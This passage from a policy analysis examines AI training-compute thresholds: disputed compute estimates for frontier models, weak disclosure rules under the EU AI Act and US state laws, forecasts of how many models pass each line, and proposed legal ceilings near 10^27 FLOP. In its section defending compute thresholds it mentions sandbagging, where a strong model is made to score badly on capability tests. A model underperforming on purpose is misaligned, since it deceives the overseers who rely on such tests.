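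Nesov was more explicit about the Opus 4 models, the tier below. With r training tokens for each of N active parameters, the usual formula becomes

C = 6 × r × N²

so an error in the assumed size of the model counts twice. Nesov checks the size against Anthropic's prices, since a bigger model costs more to run and the company presumably earns a reasonable margin. That check depends on another unknown, how fully the chips are used when serving customers.

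| Assumption for Opus 4 models | Before McCandlish's post | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chip utilisation when serving customers | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Training compute from the formula (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Both columns are meant to fit the same public prices. McCandlish's limit of 10^26, which Nesov thinks probably covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8, ruled out the first column. The second could still be too high, because McCandlish said some models took far less.

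At the long-run growth rate of 4.3-fold a year, a fourfold error in a compute estimate shifts the estimated date of a crossing by about a year. The tenfold disagreement between Nesov and Epoch AI over GPT-4.5 corresponds to about 19 months. A date for the first run above 10^27 FLOP based on estimates like these could easily be wrong by a year in either direction.

Epoch AI is more cautious about models whose developers say nothing. In its *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, it used user preferences and developers' access to compute to judge whether image and video generators, which have no standard benchmarks, might have passed 10^25 FLOP. This is a sensible way to identify large models, but it could never distinguish a training run of 9 × 10^26 FLOP from one of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP.

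Nesov's revision also lowered the guess for the Anthropic model whose pretraining has slipped to January 2027, from 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic to 1.5 × 10^27 in 16-bit, which is still above 10^27. If Anthropic treats that model as it has treated the others, the first run past the threshold could have no official compute total, only outside guesses on both sides of the threshold.

### Who has to report the total, and to whom

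Several laws use training compute to decide whom they cover, but few require anyone to report the number.

| Rule | Who receives the training total | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office and national authorities on request; the European Commission by notice above 10^25 FLOP | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The same authorities, on a standard form | Only if the developer chooses |
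| California's SB 53 | Nobody | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023 to January 2025) | The federal government received reports on training above 10^26 FLOP | No |

The EU's AI Act goes furthest in requiring developers to record and report compute. Any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document the compute used for training, the training time and the number of parameters, and the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can request that documentation. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer may report a compute estimate that it believes is accurate within 30%. If the reported total were 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 6.6 × 10^26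 to 1.2 × 10^27, so even the confidential figure might not settle whether a model like Astra had crossed 10^27 FLOP.

Europeans outside the Commission learn much less. The Act provides for a public list of models with "systemic risk", but a model's inclusion shows at most that its training compute passed 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of 10^27. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, but the top size band for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens". That band covers both Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens and the 167 trillion that a trillion-parameter model would need to reach 10^27 FLOP.

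The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter includes a form with a field for training compute and encourages companies to consider publishing the contents. In 2025 Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still requires both companies to provide the documentation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish a report with each release. The report must include details such as the model's intended uses and, for the largest companies, assessments of catastrophic risk, but it need not state how much compute was used in training. At most, a reader can infer that a model covered by the law took more than 10^26 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, doesn't require developers to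 disclose training compute either.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 briefly required companies to tell the US government about any training run above 10^26 FLOP that they had planned or under way, and about any very large computing cluster they acquired. The government did not publish these reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Grok 3, the first model with a public estimate above 10^26 FLOP, came out the following month.

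As a result, EU regulators in Brussels are better placed than any other public body to learn that an American company has passed 10^27 FLOP. They might not learn of a model that the company uses only internally, since the AI Act mostly concerns models on the EU market.

### What secrecy does to forecasts

A run that nobody can estimate won't settle the RAND question. Suppose that k models above 10^27 FLOP come out before the deadline and that each has a chance d of receiving an estimate that puts it over the line. The chance that the public record shows at least one crossing is

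1 − (1 − d)^k

If d is 30%, the share of closed systems in Costa's sample that had any compute figure, the chance of an announced crossing is 30% with one such model, 51% with two and 66% with three. Even a forecaster certain of a crossing should then put the chance of an announced one well under 86%.

The real value of d varies by company. It is high for OpenAI and xAI, whose executives talk about chips, and low for Anthropic. A probability near 86% makes sense only if a company with a high d is likely to cross in time, and the obvious candidate is Astra's successor. Past record-holders can't show how often large runs go without a compute estimate, because a model needs an estimate to hold the record. If the question resolves "No" in June 2027, that will be weak evidence that every run stayed below 10^27 FLOP.

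Missing figures also distort trends. Costa argues that analysts can't treat the gaps as random, because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the weights are open. Undisclosed runs lower the known record, but they can make the typical frontier model look too large if people assume that companies that don't disclose their compute train at the same scale as those that do. Estimates that used Astra's total in place of the missing Claude totals would have been at least nine times too high for most of them.

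Forecasts of what a 10^27 FLOP model could do rest on even less data. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Only seven systems in Costa's audit had both a time horizon and a compute figure, and all seven came from a narrow period. A line fitted to them can't separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms.

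### Debating and enforcing rules without the number

Lawmakers are already arguing about thresholds using figures that few people can check. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a proposed 10^25 FLOP cutoff would burden small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the cutoff. That figure is about right for Astra, but four days later McCandlish's post revealed that it was at least ten times too high for most of the year's Claude models, including some at the frontier. Those models therefore used no more than about ten times the proposed cutoff.

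Citizens and journalists often can't tell whether a law applies. If a new Claude model causes harm, they can't tell whether SB 53's duties for frontier models applied to it, because that depends on whether training took more than 10^26 FLOP, and only Anthropic knows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts such gaps between what developers and policymakers know among the main obstacles to good decisions about AI, and they would remain even if the science were settled.

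A regulator that receives the total in confidence can apply its own threshold. If the file also gives the parameter and token counts, the regulator can use them to check the total, as anyone can for Llama 3.1. It still depends on the developer's choices about what to count. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, says in its *Issue Brief* that compute thresholds need clear standards for measuring and reporting. Outside researchers would quickly notice if two companies counted differently, but only if they could see the files. The evaluators whom some developers now admit to their offices can't compare the figures either if their agreements keep them confidential.

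Confidentiality also stops a regulator from correcting public claims it knows are wrong. When Sacks and McCandlish gave figures that differed by a factor of ten within a week of each other, the AI Office may have had the true totals, but the Act's protection of trade secrets would have kept it from disclosing them.

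## The case for compute thresholds as a first filter in law

Most laws on frontier AI use training compute as a filter. The developer of a model above the threshold has extra duties but may still finish and sell the model. A training total can have legal effect without being public, because the developer knows the total and can tell which duties apply. All thresholds now in law are at or below 10^26 FLOP, so their value as filters depends partly on how far the frontier has moved past them.

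### Why start with compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the fullest defence of using compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that more training compute lowers a model's loss, that lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and that greater capability tends to bring greater risk, because people can misuse the model for more purposes and will rely on it more heavily. These correlations are all loose. Some abilities appear in jumps as loss falls, and the harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

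Supporters defend the compute threshold despite its limitations because a regulator needs some way to choose models before anyone knows how dangerous they are. A developer can calculate training compute from its plans, but it can't test for dangerous capabilities until the model exists. If it intends to train 200 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens, the standard formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it knows before training begins that the model will pass a 10^26 threshold.

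Compute is also a single number, and calculating it takes less work than running a capability evaluation. It is hard to game because, with the same methods, a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a worse model. A developer could game a capability test by deliberately making a strong model score badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

A compute threshold also spares small developers, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They call their price assumption optimistic, and at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation both figures roughly double. Few university laboratories could pay even the lower estimates. This protection weakens over time because the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

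Heim and Koessler conclude from these strengths and weaknesses that a crude measure should trigger duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, and that costly restrictions should wait for better evidence. A developer that passes a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights from theft, can start at the threshold, as long as the developer may drop them if the tests show they are unnecessary.

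Other fields already regulate in two steps like this. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then studies the ecological risk in depth. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, even though some of them may turn out to be harmless.

The argument has one serious weakness, which has grown since 2024. Later tests can correct the mistake when a filter catches a harmless model, but not when it misses a dangerous one, because nobody runs the tests on that model. Heim and Koessler thought better post-training was unlikely to let a model match others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. But by McCandlish's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. A 10^26 filter misses such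 models. A 10^25 filter might still catch many of them, but it would also mean examining more models that pose little risk. The case for a first filter is therefore much stronger for a low threshold than for a high one.

### The lines in law

The table shows the main general-purpose thresholds that governments have adopted, including two that no longer apply.

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Main duties above the line | What counts |
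|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | In force | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | All work to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 | Revoked January 2025 | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government | Integer or floating-point operations |
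| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Rescinded May 2025 | Export controls on model weights | Operations used in training |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 | In force | Publish a report with each release, report safety incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | Original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Starts January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Same as California |
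| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | Starts January 2027 | Similar to California's, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | Same as California |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | In force | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Cumulative training compute |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can contest this by arguing that its model falls short of that standard despite the compute used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the quality of its training data and its number of users. The Act therefore uses compute only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend.

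The EU also has a lower compute threshold, and both of its thresholds are far below 10^27 FLOP. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Providers of these models have lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the United States in 2023, along with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. In its last days, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which used 10^26 to decide which models' weights needed export controls. President Trump's administration withdrew both rules, but by then 10^26 had become the usual American figure, and California adopted it in September 2025.

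The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, then varies developers' duties by revenue. Every "frontier developer" above the threshold must publish basic information with a new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to these larger developers, so a start-up above the compute threshold would have to report incidents but would not face these fines.

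That design spares small companies more directly than a compute threshold can. It also reflects political bargaining. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's coverage by regulation. The compute threshold therefore stays at 10^26 FLOP until the legislature changes it, and only a yearly official review is in place to prompt a change.

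New York's original RAISE Act defined large developers by what they spent on compute, but a later amendment moved the law towards California's model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for each later one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and bars large developers from operating frontier models in the state unless they file a statement disclosing their ownership and contacts.

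Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The version the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they have followed their own frameworks and the law, and to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three similar state laws now amount to a national standard in practice, since the largest developers operate in all three states.

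The duties in all three states mostly concern transparency. A crude filter suits such duties because a developer whose 10^26 FLOP model turns out to be harmless will have lost some staff time and published documents that it might have published anyway. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for mandated transparency on the related ground that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

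### The same model, counted three ways

Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute, for three reasons. The research linking compute to performance was about pretraining, later stages used very little compute (usually around 1% of pretraining), and developers fine-tune models so often that recounting compute for each version would be a burden. The second reason is now out of date because reinforcement learning uses much more compute than it did. The third still partly holds, since a company may release many variants of one base model.

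Lawmakers chose broader rules. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain a model, 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training data:

| Counting rule | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, as Heim and Koessler propose | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| EU AI Act | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |

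The state figure assumes that generating synthetic data is not part of the "original training run". This is the more natural reading because the state laws name fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. The EU's recital on the subject explicitly mentions synthetic data generation. The European Commission (2025) also published guidelines with an annex on what developers should estimate and how. American lawmakers have left more of these questions to developers.

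The state laws account for models built in stages by adding a developer's later training to the total for its base model. Their definition of a frontier developer also covers a company that has only begun training but "intends to use" enough compute. The definition seems to exclude a company that fine-tunes another developer's large model, because the company itself must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP.

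According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties in the EU only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A company could therefore use three times California's threshold to modify such a model without becoming its provider under this test. The more compute the original training used, the more a company can use for modifications without taking on these duties, which is hard to justify if the modifications add dangerous abilities.

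Distillation leaves a similar gap. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, notes that New York's law covered distilled models until the amendment removed them. All three state laws would now cover a very large original model, but perhaps not the distilled copy that most customers use.

### What the law does at 10^27

None of the enacted laws in the table imposes a new duty at 10^27 FLOP. If Epoch AI raised its estimate for GPT-6 Astra from 9.4 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27, OpenAI's obligations would not change. The model is already far above the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, and the extra duties that American state laws place on large developers depend on revenue.

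A training run above 10^27 FLOP would show how far the existing legal thresholds have fallen behind the largest models. Heim and Koessler classify thresholds by their position relative to those models. In July 2024 they put the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so the US threshold of 10^26 covered only models beyond the frontier, while the EU threshold covered models at it. They called a third option, a threshold one order of magnitude lower, "a very cautious approach".

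Since then the frontier has moved up by about one band. California's threshold now covers models at the frontier. The EU's was a frontier threshold when it was adopted, but the same number is now the very cautious one and covers models well behind the frontier. When President Biden signed his order, 10^26 FLOP was almost five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. It is now about a ninth of the estimate for Astra, and the EU's threshold is about a ninety-fourth.

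The EU AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. Each advance makes it easier for the developer of an older or smaller model to contest the presumption that its model has such capabilities. A 10^27 FLOP model could therefore help the developer of a 2 × 10^25 FLOP model escape the systemic-risk duties, but only if the new model was much more capable as well as larger.

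The Commission can also change the threshold itself, and the Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect advances in algorithms and hardware. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. The EU threshold was agreed in 2023, whereas Heim and Koessler recommended checking the American one at least every couple of months.

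It is harder to decide whether a threshold should move up or down. Better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute, which favours a lower threshold. But better algorithms and cheaper chips also bring more small companies above any given threshold, which favours a higher one. Better knowledge of the risks could justify a move in either direction. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper chips don't make a model of a given size more dangerous. Raising the threshold because chips have become cheaper would save companies and regulators money but would mean accepting more risk.

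### What Congress might add

Congress could set new federal thresholds, but the proposal closest to the state laws would keep the existing threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to Maldonado, its definition matches California's wording.

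Three other proposals would give the government stronger powers. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release. None was law by 4 December, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

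Under Heim and Koessler's rule, a regulator needs better evidence than training compute to block a model. It could use compute to choose which models to examine, then use the results to decide whether to block one. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the voluntary federal testing regime in the June 2026 executive order sets no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose the models. That is more flexible, but a developer can't tell from its own plans whether it will be included.

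A regulator that has to approve models, or even test them carefully, also needs to know how many will pass its filter.

### How many models the lines will catch

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed each compute threshold by the end of 2028. They started from the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure combines an estimate of 3.4-fold a year, based on chip production and investment, with the 6.3-fold annual growth in training compute from 2017 to 2023. They gave the lower estimate three times the weight, a choice they describe as subjective.

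They then assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments, serving customers and other uses. They assumed that the largest model of each year would take between 5% and 50% of the training share, and divided the remainder among smaller models based on past patterns. Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values to get a range of results.

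The table gives their median forecasts for the cumulative number of models, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Line (FLOP) | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |

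The past pattern behind these numbers is simple. In the historical data, models that are ten times larger receive about ten times as much compute as a group. Since each of them also uses about ten times as much, every tenfold band of model size contains roughly the same number of models. In simplified form,

n ≈ ln(M / L) / s

where n is the number of new models above the line in a year, M is the training compute of that year's largest model, L is the line, and s is the largest model's share of all compute used to train released models. The middle value of s in Kumar and Manning's forecasts is about 0.16. A band just below the largest model, from M / 10 to M, then contains 2.3 / 0.16, or about 15 new models a year.

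If M grows 4.1-fold a year and the threshold stays fixed, the number of new models above it rises by about nine each year. The medians for 10^25 FLOP follow this pattern, with 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The total number of models above the threshold therefore grows by more each year, but more slowly than compute.

So far the record looks lower than the forecast, at least for the largest models. In April 2025, when Kumar and Manning published their work, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP and 2 had passed 10^26. Epoch AI listed 33 above 10^25 a few months later. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring still put the number above 10^26 at "only a handful", while the forecast for the end of the year had a median of 24 and a lower bound of 12. Epoch AI estimated that no model had passed 10^27 by 2 December, which is at the very bottom of the forecast interval.

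Missing estimates explain part of the shortfall, but some of it is probably real. Anthropic, for example, probably used far less than 40% of its compute in 2026 to train the models it released. If developers generally used 10% rather than 40%, the largest run would be a quarter of the forecast size. By the simplified formula, about nine fewer models would then pass a given threshold each year, so about 8 new models would exceed 10^26 FLOP in 2026 instead of 17.

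Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and every observed count fell inside their 90% intervals, but this is limited support because they had fitted the model to the same years. The year 2024 is a better check because they left it out of the fit. The method gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of that year, compared with 24 in Epoch AI's data, although Kumar and Manning had to supply the size of the year's largest model.

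A separate forecast by Epoch AI a month later was similar, with about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its "conservative" scenario had about 10 and 61 by those dates. The handful reported in July is closest to that scenario, which assumed that investment would level off after developers finished the clusters already under construction, but investment did not level off. If the low count is right, developers put the new chips to other uses. They could reverse that choice quickly, so a regulator would be unwise to plan on the number staying low.

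A regulator's caseload could also be smaller or larger than the forecast number of models. Some models never reach the EU or American market. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a post-trained version of V3, but a law might require a separate report for each. A company with several models would need only one safety framework. For California's law, the number of developers with more than $500 million in revenue may matter more than the number of models.

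A fixed threshold meant for a few exceptional models will eventually cover many ordinary ones. Maldonado regards this as a basic flaw in the existing definitions. Kumar and Manning take a more practical view and suggest that governments either hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or narrow the rules to cover fewer models.

### A line that follows the largest run

A regulator could narrow the rules by defining the threshold relative to the largest model. Kumar and Manning suggest noting the largest existing run at the start of each quarter and applying the rules to any new model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast is that this line would catch 14 to 16 new models in every year from 2025 to 2028. A line at about a third of the largest run would catch 6 to 8. These numbers stay level because the line rises with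 M, which keeps the ratio M / L in the formula constant.

As of 2 December 2026, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run would be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the 10^26 that California chose. This relative threshold would rise whenever a larger model appeared. If Astra's successor used 3 × 10^27 FLOP, it would rise to 3 × 10^26, and a new model trained with 2 × 10^26 would fall below it and need no special scrutiny.

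Whether a relative threshold is sensible depends on what makes a model risky. If the main danger is that nobody understands the newest and largest models, regulators should focus on those. But if a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP can help someone make a biological weapon, it doesn't become safer because another company has trained a larger one. Better algorithms would probably make new models of that size more capable each year, even as the relative threshold stopped covering them. A relative threshold makes the regulator's workload predictable, but it doesn't hold the level of risk constant.

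The line can also move abruptly. Before February 2025, the largest model with a public estimate was Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so the line would have been at 5.0 × 10^24. Grok 3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25 at the next quarterly update. A new model the size of GPT-4 would have been well above the line in January and well below it by the spring, because one company released one model. A regulator could soften such jumps by using the average of the five largest runs, or by keeping a fixed minimum line as well.

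A relative line also requires someone to know how much compute the largest run used. If Astra's estimate could be off by a factor of two either way, the correct line could be anywhere from 4.7 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Confidential reports from developers would solve that problem, but the regulator would still have to publish the line so that companies could follow it, and anyone could multiply the published figure by ten to get the size of the largest run. Under such a rule, a developer could not keep a reported 10^27 FLOP run secret for more than about three months.

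## The case for a legal ceiling at 10^27 FLOP

A legal ceiling bans training runs above a compute threshold, while a filter only selects them for scrutiny. None of the main AI laws contains a ceiling, but two proposals by people who fear losing control of AI would set one at 10^27 FLOP. Either proposal would probably make the next record-breaking training run illegal.

Heim and Koessler would not impose costly restrictions until developers have tested the model. Supporters of a ceiling reply that this is too late, because by then the developer has spent a lot of money on the model and wants to use it, and someone may steal or leak it.

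### Aguirre's limits

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which an AI system runs at 10^20 FLOP/s. Companies would have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. His reason for the training cap is that no system trained by March 2025 had used that much compute, and he does not calculate where danger begins. He adds that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a higher or lower limit. Grok 3, released in February 2025, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cap left room for roughly one doubling and would have kept training compute near the 2025 frontier.

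Aguirre intends the cap to prevent runaway superintelligence. He doesn't expect it to stop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, so he proposes other rules for AGI. Developers would be liable for any harm their systems caused, even if they weren't at fault, unless they could show that a system was safe or lacked one of the three properties. They would need official approval of a safety plan before training a system strong in all three.

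The United States would act first by asking companies to stop any run that might exceed the cap. This would include foreign companies that do business there or use American-made chips. A treaty with China and other chip-making countries would follow, along with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The US could lift its pause if other countries refused to join.

Aguirre's counting rules are broader than those in any of the American state laws. He counts every computation that could have changed a model's output, tracing back until he reaches a point where a human made a significant change to the input. In practice:

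- A fine-tuned model's total includes the original model's training, the fine-tuning, and the preparation of the fine-tuning data.
- A distilled model's total includes the training of the larger model it learned from.
- If another model wrote the training data, its training counts too.
- Trial models that people examine and discard don't count.

A company therefore couldn't avoid the cap by training a huge model privately and selling a small copy. It could still run as many experiments as it liked.

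The speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to AI models working together as one system. By Aguirre's conversion, that is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. A model with one trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP to generate a token, so the limit would still allow up to 50 million tokens a second, or a million linked copies each generating 50 tokens a second.

### *A Narrow Path*

*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and co-authors at the campaign group ControlAI, is a plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Like Aguirre's proposal, it would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence above 10^25 FLOP, but its limit on computing speed is ten times lower, at 10^19 FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare its limits with those of other proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*.

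That difference could matter more than the shared ceiling. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief with the same licensing thresholds, applies its lower speed threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s to whole data centres. If the 10^19 limit also covers data centres used for training, the largest legal site would have about 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. In 8.6 months, the longest run that Epoch AI thinks makes economic sense, it could perform only about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The speed limit would then restrict training more than the 10^27 ceiling does, and the 100,000 Blackwell chips that trained Astra would have been at 25 times that limit.

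ControlAI would also ban some kinds of AI at any size, including superintelligence and AI systems that improve other AI systems. In July 2026, research done by AI systems used about 12% of Anthropic's AI research compute. Much of that work would presumably break the ban on AI systems that improve others, even if every model involved was trained with well under 10^27 FLOP.

### Why others want a much lower ceiling

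The strictest proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, and Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 as that proposal's limit.

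| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Speed limit (FLOP/s) | H100s needed to reach the ban in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 322,000 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 322,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – | 3,200 |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^24 | 10^22 | – | 320 |

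The last column assumes 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic.

Groups with similar fears propose ceilings that differ by a factor of a thousand, though they don't disagree much about the models of 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the frontier models of the time as not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Its proposed treaty would let people keep using existing models, however large, and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP.

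A ceiling just above the largest existing model makes sense if a dangerous model would take much more compute to train and better algorithms won't quickly reduce that amount. MIRI rejects both assumptions. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence or an AI that can do AI research by itself. The known scaling laws relate compute to pretraining loss, which is hard to translate into real abilities, and they hold only while algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

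MIRI also expected a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, during which models trained with 10^24 FLOP would keep improving. If efficiency rises threefold a year, lowering the ceiling a thousandfold would offset a little over six years of algorithmic progress.

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the warning in *AI 2027* that developers could cross critical danger thresholds in 2027 or 2028. They prefer a compute limit to a limit on measured abilities because tests can't detect failures nobody has thought of.

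A ceiling as low as 10^24 FLOP would affect university laboratories and start-ups as well as the largest companies, because a run of that size costs about a million dollars. It would also have outlawed DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A low ceiling is also harder to enforce, because 320 chips are much easier to hide than 322,000. MIRI acknowledges this drawback but gives it little weight. One reader of MIRI's explanation objected that a plan should start from what governments can enforce, because superintelligence might need so little compute that no ceiling could prevent it.

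### The ceiling against the models of 2026

Aguirre's cap would not have stopped any model with an official estimate in the 21 months after he proposed it. Astra's central estimate, 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, is 6% below the cap. Most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, under a tenth of the cap. backslashN, a LessWrong user, notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so an omission of later training doesn't explain why it is so low.

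Aguirre's counting rules make these verdicts less certain. If GPT-4.5 had written some of Astra's training data, the rules would add GPT-4.5's training compute to Astra's total. Epoch AI's mid-2025 estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would bring Astra to 1.004 × 10^27, just over the cap. No public evidence shows that OpenAI did this, but developers commonly use older models to write training data for newer ones.

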